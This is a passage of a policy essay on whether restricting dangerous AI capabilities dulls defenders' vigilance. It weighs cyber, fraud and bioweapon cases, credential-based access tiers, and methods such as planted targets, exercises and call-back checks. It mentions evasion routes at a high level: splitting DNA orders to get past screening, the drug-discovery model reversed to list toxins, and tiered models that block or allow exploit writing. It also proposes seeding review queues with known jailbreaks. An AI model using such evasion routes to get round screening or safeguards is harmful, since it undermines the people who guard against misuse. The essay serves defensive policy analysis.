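However, wider access does help organisations that can fix their own code. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point about fuzzers, since defenders outside the programme made good use of a tool that anyone could buy. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was holding back, so the example does not show that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview as well.

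Anthropic has widened access in stages. In June it gave around 150 more organisations in 15 countries access, CyberScoop reported, and began shifting its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches to users. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its newer models. In a test on 50 hacking tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users at the first level, which is for defensive work. It blocked none at the second level, which is for people with permission to attack the systems they are testing.

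Some 200 organisations are a tiny fraction of those that need protection, but they include companies whose software runs almost everywhere. They may therefore cover a large share of exposed systems, possibly more than the 42% at which delay breaks even in the earlier example. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies benefit only when they install the patches, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient.

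Fixing a flaw can create a short-lived danger, because developers of open-source software often publish a fix before it reaches users, and the fix can reveal the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks. A programme that produces thousands of fixes therefore needs users to update quickly, especially once attackers have capable open-weight models.

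### Did the restriction calm people or alarm them?

Governments and companies seem to have become more worried after Anthropic decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public, whereas they should have relaxed if the scarcity argument applied to it. Anthropic had announced that the model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which was alarming whether or not anyone else could use it. CyberScoop reported that governments and financial institutions were reviewing the risks. According to Anthropic, the project also prompted many organisations without access to check their own code with models they could get.

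In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in a Lawfare newsletter, thought the agencies had concluded that nobody could restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users any longer. If so, they issued the warning partly because they expected restriction to fail. A government that believed a restriction would work might have been much less alarmed.

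Companies are also changing how they handle software flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the limit will fall to 30 days in 2028. These deadlines put pressure on companies to patch faster, though the policy may have more to do with AI in general than with the decision to restrict one model.

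We don't know how people would have reacted to an immediate public release. It might have frightened them even more, and the jump in hacking ability may have affected their reaction more than the restriction did. But the evidence from these months doesn't fit well with the idea that restricting a model makes people forget about it. At most, it shows that it is easier to alarm people than to get them to prepare. When Kapoor and Narayanan looked for federal action on resilience, one of the few recent examples they found was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cyber risks.

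A restriction can alarm people only if they hear about it. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, the announcement started a public argument about machine-written fake news. If a company discovered a dangerous capability and kept it secret, defenders would get neither the model nor the warning, and exposure could keep growing. Defenders' preparation may therefore depend more on whether a company announces a restriction than on whether it restricts or releases the model.

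People may also take announcements less seriously if nothing bad follows. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been available for over a month without much visible harm. Within weeks, there were so many disclosures of critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and accepted that "fine" understated the turbulence to come.

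In an attack named after one of the flaws, a suspected China-linked group took full control of 25 servers and broke into a network affiliated with the US government. The attackers had help from AI, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The attack came about six months after Glasswing launched, roughly as long as the lag in hacking ability. The timing suggests that the buffer was ending before defenders had finished. It doesn't show that the restriction had left them worse prepared, since disclosures would also rise if defenders were looking harder.

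A month without visible harm after a release is weak evidence that a model is safe, because attackers need time to learn what it can do and victims may take even longer to notice a break-in. Officials who wait for visible harm before they fund defences would lose much of the time that a delay had given them.

### Disasters as warnings

Some people in online discussions of AI safety take the argument much further. They believe that AI systems will keep improving faster than anyone can make them safe, so disasters are bound to happen. They argue that an early disaster would probably do less damage because it would involve a weaker system, and that it might frighten the public and governments into preparing for worse ones. They conclude that measures that only delay a disaster make it more damaging.

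The value of such a warning depends on how likely the later disaster is. Suppose an early disaster does 100 units of harm and a later one would do 1,000. If the later one is certain, the early one has to reduce the later one's harm by more than 10% to be worth having. If the later one has only a 20% chance, its expected harm is 200 units, and the warning would have to cut that by more than half. The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that disaster is inevitable. Repeated delays and good use of each adaptation buffer might make that claim false.

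The early internet offers some evidence that restricting AI could leave defenders less prepared, since companies improved their defences in response to worms and teenage hackers. But Kapoor and Narayanan think government help with cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the harm in that period, so the attacks may have been a needlessly harmful way to learn.

Governments have responded to other disasters with restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version. Earlier, terrorist attacks with dynamite had contributed to the growth of government surveillance. After a disaster involving AI, governments might similarly tighten control of the models and do little to help hospitals or power companies.

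Nobody can choose the size of the first disaster. A company may recover from a ransomware attack within weeks, but an engineered virus could spread around the world before anyone learned from it. Even if a disaster did help defenders prepare, its victims would not have agreed to be harmed for that purpose, and attackers would learn from it too.

Tests can provide some of the same warning as a real catastrophe, with far less harm. AISI used simulated networks to measure the jump in AI hacking ability in spring 2026, and says the results from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. People may take a test less seriously, but a government can repeat tests every few months and include threats that have not yet hurt anybody.

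Even people who see value in early disasters can think it immoral to weaken safeguards to cause one. Some would instead like AI companies to be more open about what their internal models can do and how those models have misbehaved. A company could publish that information while still restricting access to the models.

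## Which AI capabilities are worth restricting despite this effect?

A restriction that reduces total harm may still not be worthwhile, because nearly every restriction on an AI model also blocks legitimate work. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell proposed a framework for weighing the reduction in harm against the legitimate work blocked. It builds on their Misuse Chain, the three stages mentioned earlier in which someone acquires a capability, the misuse causes harm, and society responds.

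Restrictions act at the first stage of the misuse chain, when it is hardest to tell what a user intends. A question about how to hack a network could come from a criminal or from a security professional looking for weaknesses. Later stages provide more evidence of intent, such as what the user produced and what they did with it. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to act later where that works, as the police mostly do.

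They express the trade-off as a product of two ratios:

trade-off = value ratio × targetedness ratio.

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. If blocking a request stops it completely, the targetedness ratio is the share of misuses the restriction blocks divided by the share of legitimate uses it blocks. When the product of the two ratios is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys in legitimate value.

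Suppose people misuse a model 1,000 times a year, doing $1,000 of harm each time, and use it legitimately a million times a year, gaining $2 each time. The total harm is half the total benefit, so the value ratio is 0.5. A filter that blocks 80% of the misuses and 5% of the legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 16. The product of the two ratios is 8, so the harm the filter prevents ($800,000) is eight times the legitimate value it blocks ($100,000).

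This assumes that each misuse that gets through does no more harm than before, which is false if the scarcity argument is right. If each of the 200 remaining misuses did twice as much harm, the filter would prevent only $600,000 of harm, and the product would fall to 6. The filter would still be worth having unless the harm per misuse rose at least 4.5-fold.

A filter that blocks more legitimate uses is easier to outweigh. If it blocked 35% of them, it would cost $700,000, and a 50% rise in the harm per misuse would cancel its advantage, even though total harm would still be far lower than without the filter. So the scarcity argument can rule out a restriction that reduces total harm, but only if the restriction was barely worthwhile before counting that rise.

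*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter version of Anderljung and Hazell's paper, lists three conditions that favour restriction: the potential harm is especially large, other measures don't work well enough alone, and access can be restricted in a targeted way. Nuclear weapons meet the second condition because they are very hard to defend against. One targeted method is to watch for users who repeatedly produce suspicious content and limit their access, which leaves most other people unaffected.

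The condition about other measures also weakens the scarcity argument, which applies only where vigilance offers some protection. Even there, a restriction can be worthwhile if it prevents enough attacks. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would encounter 300 times as much spam without anti-spam technology. Filters would therefore increase the total harm from spam only if they made each message that gets through more than 300 times as harmful.

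### Keeping catastrophic capabilities from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, favours letting a technology spread widely if it mainly helps defenders, and restricting it if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The paper treats the choice as debatable when the technology favours attackers but the harm would stay local.

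They put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the group to restrict. A cure for an engineered virus takes time to develop, and the virus spreads in the meantime. Power and water companies often run software that nobody has updated for years, because they can't interrupt the service or because the developer has gone out of business. Fraud would probably fall into the debatable group, since it usually harms one person or company at a time.

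Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced AI chips, companies guard their model weights, and safeguards stop dangerous use of models the public can access. They aim to stop terrorists and small hostile states, but think it implausible that American companies could keep their weights from a superpower's spies without crippling themselves, partly because many of the companies' researchers are Chinese nationals.

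They think publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction is potentially far worse, because terrorists could then use the model and nobody could take it back. They would like governments to agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that such controls give governments time to build resilience but are not a permanent solution, which is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. Hendrycks and colleagues think politicians may be more willing to pay for resilience when AI is prominent in public debate and the economy is growing. But if the scarcity argument is right, a successful restriction would make the danger less prominent and the funding harder to get.

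### Access by verified credentials

A filter that sees only a request cannot reliably identify who sent it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might an attacker who has split a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones. Users can also lie in the request about who they are.

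Wybitul would instead check users' credentials, which are hard to fake. A classifier would sort the model's answers into risk categories, and the model would give high-risk answers only to users with the right credentials. In the simplest version, everyday answers need no credentials, while answers about advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and hacking require a work email address and confirmation from the user's institution. When the classifier is unsure, the model answers but keeps a record for review. Wybitul accepts that this would reduce privacy, give people unequal access and inconvenience some users through false alarms.

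AI companies already use credentials to decide who can get help with hacking. OpenAI shows how three versions of GPT-5.5 respond to the same requests. The ordinary version refuses to write an exploit for a published software flaw, while the version for verified defenders writes it. Both refuse to try the exploit on a live server. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions and the strictest checks on its users, will do that.

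Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks applicants to prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they protect their own systems. Individuals can get only the lowest of its three levels. For the highest level, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new organisation. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the tools or force an approved organisation to hand over its access.

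Credentials are better evidence of who someone is than of what they intend. In the bioterrorism risk estimates described earlier, people with a doctorate in laboratory biology were at least five times as likely to attempt an attack as the novices whom AI might help. A system that admits only biologists would admit the riskier people, although there are far fewer of them and many could already do the work without AI.

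Credentials could also weaken monitoring, because reviewers may stop looking closely at verified users if those users almost never misuse a model. Someone who stole a verified account would then face less scrutiny. Both companies require approved users to protect their accounts against phishing, and Anthropic generally requires them to let it keep their data for monitoring.

### Fraud and impersonation

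The scarcity argument should be strongest for fraud, because the victim is often the last person who can stop it and attempts are common enough for people to learn from them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) now receives a few thousand complaints a day, many of them about fraud.

In 2025 people reported losing $893 million in 22,364 cases linked to AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). These cases made up about 2% of all complaints to the FBI and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles the damage, because investment scams tend to cause large losses with or without AI, and they are overrepresented in the AI cases. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that they accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, which is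 about 71%, compared with 41% of losses overall.

The true losses from crimes that use AI may be higher, because victims don't always know when a criminal has used it. A small share of investment losses were linked to AI, from which iTnews infers that most victims fail to recognise when AI was used. The small share could also mean that most of the scams didn't involve AI.

If a restriction had prevented all the recorded AI fraud, and no criminals had switched to other methods, complaints would have fallen by about 2%. Losses from the remaining fraud would have had to rise by 4.5% for carelessness to cancel the benefit. People seem unlikely to become that much more careless while they still face 98% of the earlier fraud. If AI's real share were ten times as high, complaints would fall by about 22%, but the remaining losses would have to rise by 75% to cancel the benefit.

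People could still become less wary of one particular trick. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes scams in which criminals clone someone's voice and call a relative, pretending to be that person in trouble. Someone who is careful with emails may still trust a daughter's voice. Suppose one in ten people who receive such a call now pays, and half of the others refuse only because they suspect a clone. If nobody suspected one, 55% would pay. A restriction would then have to stop more than 82% of the calls to guarantee lower losses. But people can learn about cloning from warnings, so they don't have to receive fake calls to stay suspicious.

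In the phishing experiments, training made little difference, and people seemed to learn more from attacks that had hurt them. Banks get far more practice at spotting fraud than their customers do because they see millions of payments, so fraud is not rare for them. Anderljung and Hazell point to an American law that lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. The bank may have to bear the loss, which gives it a reason to look for fraud.

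A restriction on writing scam emails is poorly targeted, because a scam email can look just like a marketing email. Criminals can also run scams without AI. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. That is nearly three times the 2020 total and about four times all the losses the FBI linked to AI.

Anderljung and Hazell see more promise in measures that make misuse easier to trace. A company can log suspicious requests, investigate users who make many of them, and put invisible marks in images so that social media companies can recognise them. These measures can lower the harm per misuse, because each remaining misuse is easier to catch. However, people may trust anything without a mark, as they did with unlabelled headlines in the fact-checking experiments. A criminal could exploit that trust by using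 an open-weight model to make unmarked images.

### Cyberattacks

Ordinary employees can stop a phishing email but can't see a flaw in their company's software, so that part of the defence depends on security teams, the people who maintain the software, and the managers who pay for both. Criminals attack companies all the time without advanced AI, so these professionals would still have work to do if AI were restricted. They might still neglect rarer threats, such as an attack on a power grid.

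The damage from one successful attack varies widely. A company may only have to reinstall a few computers, but an attack on a power company could destroy transformers that take years to replace. Practice helps an organisation when it can act on what it learns. A browser company that finds a flaw can quickly send its users an update, while a water company with equipment from a defunct supplier may be unable to fix the flaw. The same AI model could therefore help the defender more in the first case and the attacker more in the second.

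*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends choosing who gets access to a capability according to how dangerous it is and how well each defender could use it. Developers would share low-risk tools widely and encourage people to use them, give medium-risk tools to selected defenders with monitoring, and give the most dangerous tools to very few. Organisations without access could still benefit. For example, a government or company that controlled a powerful hacking model could use it to test a hospital's defences without giving the hospital the model. The hospital would get realistic practice, and attackers would have one fewer place to steal the model from.

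The developers' recent programmes resemble this approach. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August for approved users only. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for the company's models to organisations that help secure open-source software, partly by fixing flaws in widely used projects. This addresses the shortage of fixes under Project Glasswing, though the credits pay for computing, not maintainers' time.

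Temporarily restricting the strongest hacking models looks worthwhile if defenders get early access to them. The restriction could make each remaining attack more harmful, mostly because managers who felt safer would spend less on security. But the reaction to Mythos Preview suggests that a public restriction can alarm managers instead, at least the first time.

### Biological weapons

A train passenger can't tell that someone nearby has released a virus, and by the time people fall ill, it may have spread to other cities. The public therefore has almost no vigilance to lose before an attack, although doctors and health agencies can limit the damage by recognising an outbreak early.

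Most of the checking falls to little-known organisations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists who is responsible for each step and what is missing. Companies that make synthetic DNA are supposed to verify their customers and screen their orders, but buyers can evade screening by splitting an order into fragments or using AI to redesign a sequence. AI developers have no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Regulators have no binding system for verifying who orders DNA or gets access to the models.

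People who screen DNA orders have the same problem as the cashier, only much worse. A screener may work for an entire career without seeing a real attack, and that rarity may already have made screeners less careful. But if restrictions on AI cut malicious orders from one in 10 million to one in 100 million, screeners would not notice the difference, so experience could hardly make them any less careful. A more realistic worry is that governments could cut screening budgets because they believed AI safeguards had solved the problem.

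Attacks also provide too little practice to be worth tolerating. Hospitals and health agencies learn from natural outbreaks, which restrictions on AI don't make rarer.

It is unclear how much AI helps would-be attackers now. An early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% on a test of practical virology, better than all the human experts who had taken it. In a randomised laboratory trial, however, there were signs that AI helped people with individual tasks, but it did not significantly increase their success at completing all the core tasks. A model can apparently do well on virology tests without making a beginner competent in a laboratory. Newer models may help more, and underestimating them could lead to a pandemic.

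Restricting detailed help with dangerous viruses comes close to meeting all three of Anderljung and Hazell's conditions. The potential harm is enormous, other defences are weak, and relatively few people need the help. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends that models withhold the most dangerous material from nearly everyone, give other sensitive material to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them, and share the rest freely.

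*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes similar controls on training data. Approved researchers could work with hazardous data in a secure computing environment, which might release only statistics or summaries that nobody could use as instructions.

*BioTIER* noted in July that nobody had yet systematically introduced credentials for AI in biology. OpenAI had begun to do so with GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply to use it since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related programme for vetted partners who build defences against biological threats.

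Restricting models will not be enough to prevent misuse. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in their own drug-discovery software, which normally avoids toxic molecules. Within hours, the software, running on a 2015 MacBook, had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built it from public data, so limiting access to one company's model would not have stopped someone else from doing the same. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on making the substances probably matter more than restricting models. Controls on production also seem to matter more for viruses, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's case for screening DNA orders.

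| | Fraud | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to stay alert | Victims and banks | Security teams and software maintainers | DNA companies, AI developers and health agencies |
| How often attacks occur | All the time | All the time, but severe ones are rare | Almost never |
| Whether practice helps | A little | Yes, if the organisation can fix what it finds | Mainly with the response, and natural outbreaks provide it |
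| How bad one success can be | Someone loses their savings | A long power cut | A pandemic |
| How restriction could raise harm per misuse | People trust familiar voices again | Companies spend less on security | Governments neglect their preparations |
| What seems worth restricting | Repeated suspicious use, with logs and marks that help trace it | The strongest models, for a limited time and with early access for defenders | Detailed help with dangerous viruses, for as long as possible |

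The argument that restricting a capability makes each remaining misuse more harmful is most plausible for fraud, where broad restrictions were already hard to justify, and least plausible for biological weapons, where the case for restriction is strongest.

### Defenders without tools

Restrictions can also make each remaining attack more harmful by keeping tools from defenders, even if defenders are as careful as ever. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this an "offensive overhang". Attackers may get a similar capability from an open-weight model, by theft or through their own research, while defenders who follow the rules go without. Critics of restriction can make this argument without relying on the scarcity argument.

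Suppose a hospital's software has 100 serious flaws. An ordinary tool finds 40 of them, and a stronger, restricted tool finds 80. If the hospital can use only the ordinary tool, it leaves 60 flaws open instead of 20, so an attacker with the stronger tool has about three times as many targets.

Credentials help only the defenders who qualify. Anthropic may turn away an organisation because of its legal environment or because Anthropic can't verify what it does. The defenders who most need help, such as small hospitals with poor security, may be the least likely to qualify. A hospital could instead hire an approved security company. Anthropic lets these companies apply to use the model on a customer's systems, provided that the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. But a hospital that can't afford its own security staff may not be able to afford a security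 company either.

The other part of the critics' reply is Toner's point that restrictions have to become more intrusive as AI gets cheaper. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals, sellers would need licences for high-end chips and would record every recipient. The chips could report their location and stop working if they crossed a border without permission, and cameras would confirm that the chips stayed in their data centres. Such intrusion might be tolerable while dangerous models need thousands of these chips, but not once those models can run on a gaming computer.

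Governments are also becoming more involved in releases. In June President Trump signed an executive order under which officials could vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, O'Brien reported. The order described participation as voluntary, but that month the government forced one company to withdraw its models and asked another to limit a release. Officials who can decide which defenders get a model could favour political allies or use their power over the company for other purposes.

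The objections to restricting AI capabilities are strongest for hacking, because defenders need the same tools as attackers and there is no physical ingredient to control. They are weaker for biological weapons, because few defenders need instructions for making a dangerous virus. An attacker also still needs materials, equipment and laboratory time, so governments can watch for suspicious purchases without monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

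The bar can also be higher for publishing a model's weights than for offering it on a company's servers, because nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If someone found a way to make a pandemic virus quickly from ordinary supplies, controls on materials would no longer be enough, and the choice would be between much wider surveillance and a much higher risk.

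## Can vigilance be kept up while misuse stays rare?

Airport security has the vigilance problem in an extreme form. Screeners have to recognise a bomb in an X-ray image of a bag even if they have never seen a real one at work. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce a remedy called threat image projection, in which software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' real bags. These images are planted targets, harmless fakes mixed into real work so that people keep meeting what they are looking for. Many countries now require the technique, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

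A screener who suspects a bag presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the weapon was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system also records the fakes the screener misses, and screeners in the EU who score too low must take extra training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The airport aimed to put the fake images in 2.9% of bags, and the average screener saw 345 of them every six months, or about two a day. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of those. Screeners who caught more of the fake images also found more of the real items.

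The planted images are therefore a reasonable measure of a screener's skill. The study doesn't show that they keep screeners alert, because every screener saw them, which left no comparison group. Screeners caught more of the fakes over the years, but they may have learned to recognise images that the airport reused. Buser and colleagues also couldn't measure false alarms, because the system counted all rejected bags together, including those with too much liquid.

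### More hits and more false alarms

Laboratory experiments can measure both misses and false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe one by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers added ten bursts of 40 bags in which half contained a target, and told people after each of those bags whether they had been right. With these bursts, people were no more likely to miss a rare target than a common one. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell bags with a target from bags without one, stayed about the same.

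Two later studies, one with airport screeners, found that bursts improved sensitivity as well. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen searches, and Wolfe and colleagues' version added 40% to the work.

Chen and Howe tried planting targets throughout a search task. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every breast scan, and they wanted to know whether one reader with planted tumours would do better for the same workload. Their volunteers searched images for a letter T or a blurred disc that resembled a tumour. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 planted images for every 100 original ones. People found more of the real targets and probably raised more false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advised against trying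 the method in a clinic.

Suppose the ideal observer described earlier has a d′ of 3, one bag in a million contains a bomb, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. The observer misses 99.9% of the bombs. If planted bombs appear in 2.9% of bags and the observer treats them as real, the miss rate falls to 37%. False alarms rise from almost none to 0.38% of bags, or about 6,000 needless searches for every real bomb found. An airport can accept that, since a search takes a few minutes and a bomb could kill hundreds of people. But a bank that froze 6,000 honest payments to stop one ordinary fraud would soon lose customers.

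A planted target also has to resemble the real threat. In another of Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of searches did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Chen and Howe report that frequent tools did help people find a rare tool, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the bursts as the only remedy that worked. If resemblance also matters outside the laboratory, fake phishing emails will not prepare people for a phone call in a cloned voice.

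Tiredness seems to be less of a problem than one might expect. The Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) cites a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes, but *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found no decline in performance over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks. Breaks did make the hour less unpleasant.

AI companies could add planted targets to the flagged conversations their staff review. In the earlier example, a filter produced about 10,000 false alerts and 95 true ones. Adding 430 known jailbreaks to the reviewers' queue would raise the share of true or planted alerts from 1% to 5%, while increasing the reviewers' work by only 4%. The company could give reviewers immediate feedback because it knows which alerts it planted, and it wouldn't have to deceive any customers. DNA companies could do much the same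 with fake orders for dangerous sequences.

### Fake banknotes with a reward

Planting targets among the public is much harder. Van der Horst and colleagues suggested that central banks consider circulating fake notes and rewarding people who report them.

There were about 24 billion euro notes in 2019, so a central bank would need to plant 24 million fakes to make up one note in 1,000. Someone who receives two notes a day would then get a planted fake only about every 16 months. To match the rate at the European airport, the bank would need around 700 million fakes.

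Rewards might partly make up for this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

Van der Horst and colleagues left aside the legal constraints, which would be considerable. Knowingly spending a fake is generally a crime, so lawmakers would have to decide what happens to a shopper who recognises a planted note and spends it anyway. The central bank would also have to refund people who accepted a planted note by mistake, or it would be taking their money. It would have to limit rewards to notes with a hidden mark, because otherwise counterfeiters could print fakes and hand them in for the reward.

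Van der Horst and colleagues warn that people who expect more fakes also reject more genuine notes, which could make cash payments less smooth. A central bank that spent public money on raising that expectation would be reducing trust in its own notes. Notes that are easier to check avoid this problem. A shop manager who wants to keep cashiers alert could occasionally hand them a marked fake and take it back afterwards.

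### Rehearsing an attack

Organisations can learn from exercises what a serious attack would require of them without suffering one. On 18 May 2026, the finance ministries, central banks and supervisors of the G7 countries rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). North American electricity companies hold an exercise called GridEx every two years. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that more than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, up from over 250 in 2023, partly because the organisers had made it easier to join.

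Neither exercise seems to have been mainly about AI. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) describes a GridEx scenario involving a sporting event, drones and military threats. The limited focus on AI may not matter much, since a power company has to restore its systems in much the same way whether or not the attacker used AI. AI could make attacks faster or more numerous, though, and regulators are starting to plan for that. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption.

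The G7's plans are less definite. Japan's finance minister said in October that the group would hold exercises on AI-driven attacks (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, 2026). The official statement said only that ministers had discussed how to strengthen their preparedness (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *G7*), and a day later officials had not announced a date (EconoTimes, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2026).

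It is hard to tell how much exercises help. The organisers of GridEx, a power-grid security exercise, published recommendations in March 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026), but attendance and recommendations don't show that a power cut would now be shorter. Recovery time would be a better measure. For example, a hospital could restore a copy of its patient records from backup every few months and see whether it was getting faster, without interrupting treatment.

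The benefit also fades as people leave. If a fifth of a company's staff leave each year, 36% of those who took part in one GridEx will be gone by the next, two years later.

### Demonstrations and incident reports

Public demonstrations can keep people's idea of a threat accurate while the threat stays rare. In spring 2026, after AI tools found new flaws in financial software, banks in the United States, Europe and Japan tightened their security and fixed older systems faster, according to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*. Smaller banks relied on what larger ones told them. The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, mentions reports that some central banks questioned banks about their exposure to the new models. These responses did not require anyone to lose money first, although it is unclear how long the concern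 will last.

Politicians can take part in demonstrations too. In July, members of the US Congress had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a war game about Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). This could matter more than training employees, because lawmakers decide whether hospitals and utilities get money for their defences.

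Incident reports do something similar with real attacks. Suppose a hospital faces a serious AI-assisted attack once every 50 years. Its security staff may never see one, but if 1,000 such hospitals share their reports, each will hear of about 20 a year. Reports of failed attacks are also useful, since they provide warning without the damage. The FBI's 2025 figures on AI-linked fraud are a real but incomplete example.

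Reports that cover only successful attacks can make people too worried, as may have happened when Canadian shops refused large banknotes after news of counterfeiting. Including the number of attempts, payments or patients would help readers judge the risk. Even accurate reports may do little to help a clerk checking invoices if, as in Lau and Huang's experiment, experience affects people more than instructions do. Reports are probably more useful to the managers who set budgets and procedures.

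Attackers can read these reports too. The BIS notes that cheaper models can carry out an attack for as little as $50 to $100. A bank can use that figure to estimate how many criminals could afford to attack it, but criminals can also learn from it that they don't need an expensive model. A report can often describe the target, the damage and the warning signs without the method. When defenders need the method to find the same flaw in their own systems, the publisher can share it with them privately and wait for a fix before publishing it.

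### Checks that don't rely on attention

Some checks work even if nobody is suspicious. Under a call-back rule, an employee who receives new bank details for a supplier has to phone the supplier on a number already on file before paying. A convincing email or cloned voice doesn't help the attacker, because the employee makes the call. Families can do the same when someone calls claiming to be a relative, by hanging up and ringing the relative back.

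People may start to skip the call after years of genuine requests, so the rule works best when the payment software blocks each payment until a second person confirms it. Banks can automate part of the check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer of a mismatch before the transfer. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance, but the customer can still ignore the warning.

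For software flaws, the equivalent is automatic patching, in which computers install fixes without human approval. In May 2026 the British authorities told financial firms to speed up patching and encouraged them to use automated defences, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. But the ESRB (2026), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, points out that the tests that regulators require before a change, which are meant to keep systems stable, may delay defensive updates.

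Skipping the tests is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some in hospitals. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has warned that faster patching could cause operational problems if testing and recovery don't keep up (Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). A company can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later.

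These checks cause less suspicion than planted targets and need less concentration, but a mistake in one can affect every machine or payment at once. A call-back also delays every honest change of bank details by a few minutes, though a company can manage that delay more easily than a busy shop could examine every banknote.

### How much of a restriction's benefit survives

Suppose a company receives 100 fraudulent payment requests a year, and its staff stop 80 and pay 20. A restriction on AI then removes 80 of the requests. If staff stay as alert as before, they pay four of the remaining 20. If they relax and stop only 40%, they pay 12, so the restriction prevents eight losses instead of 16. Planted requests that kept the staff alert would prevent the other eight losses but cause some false alarms.

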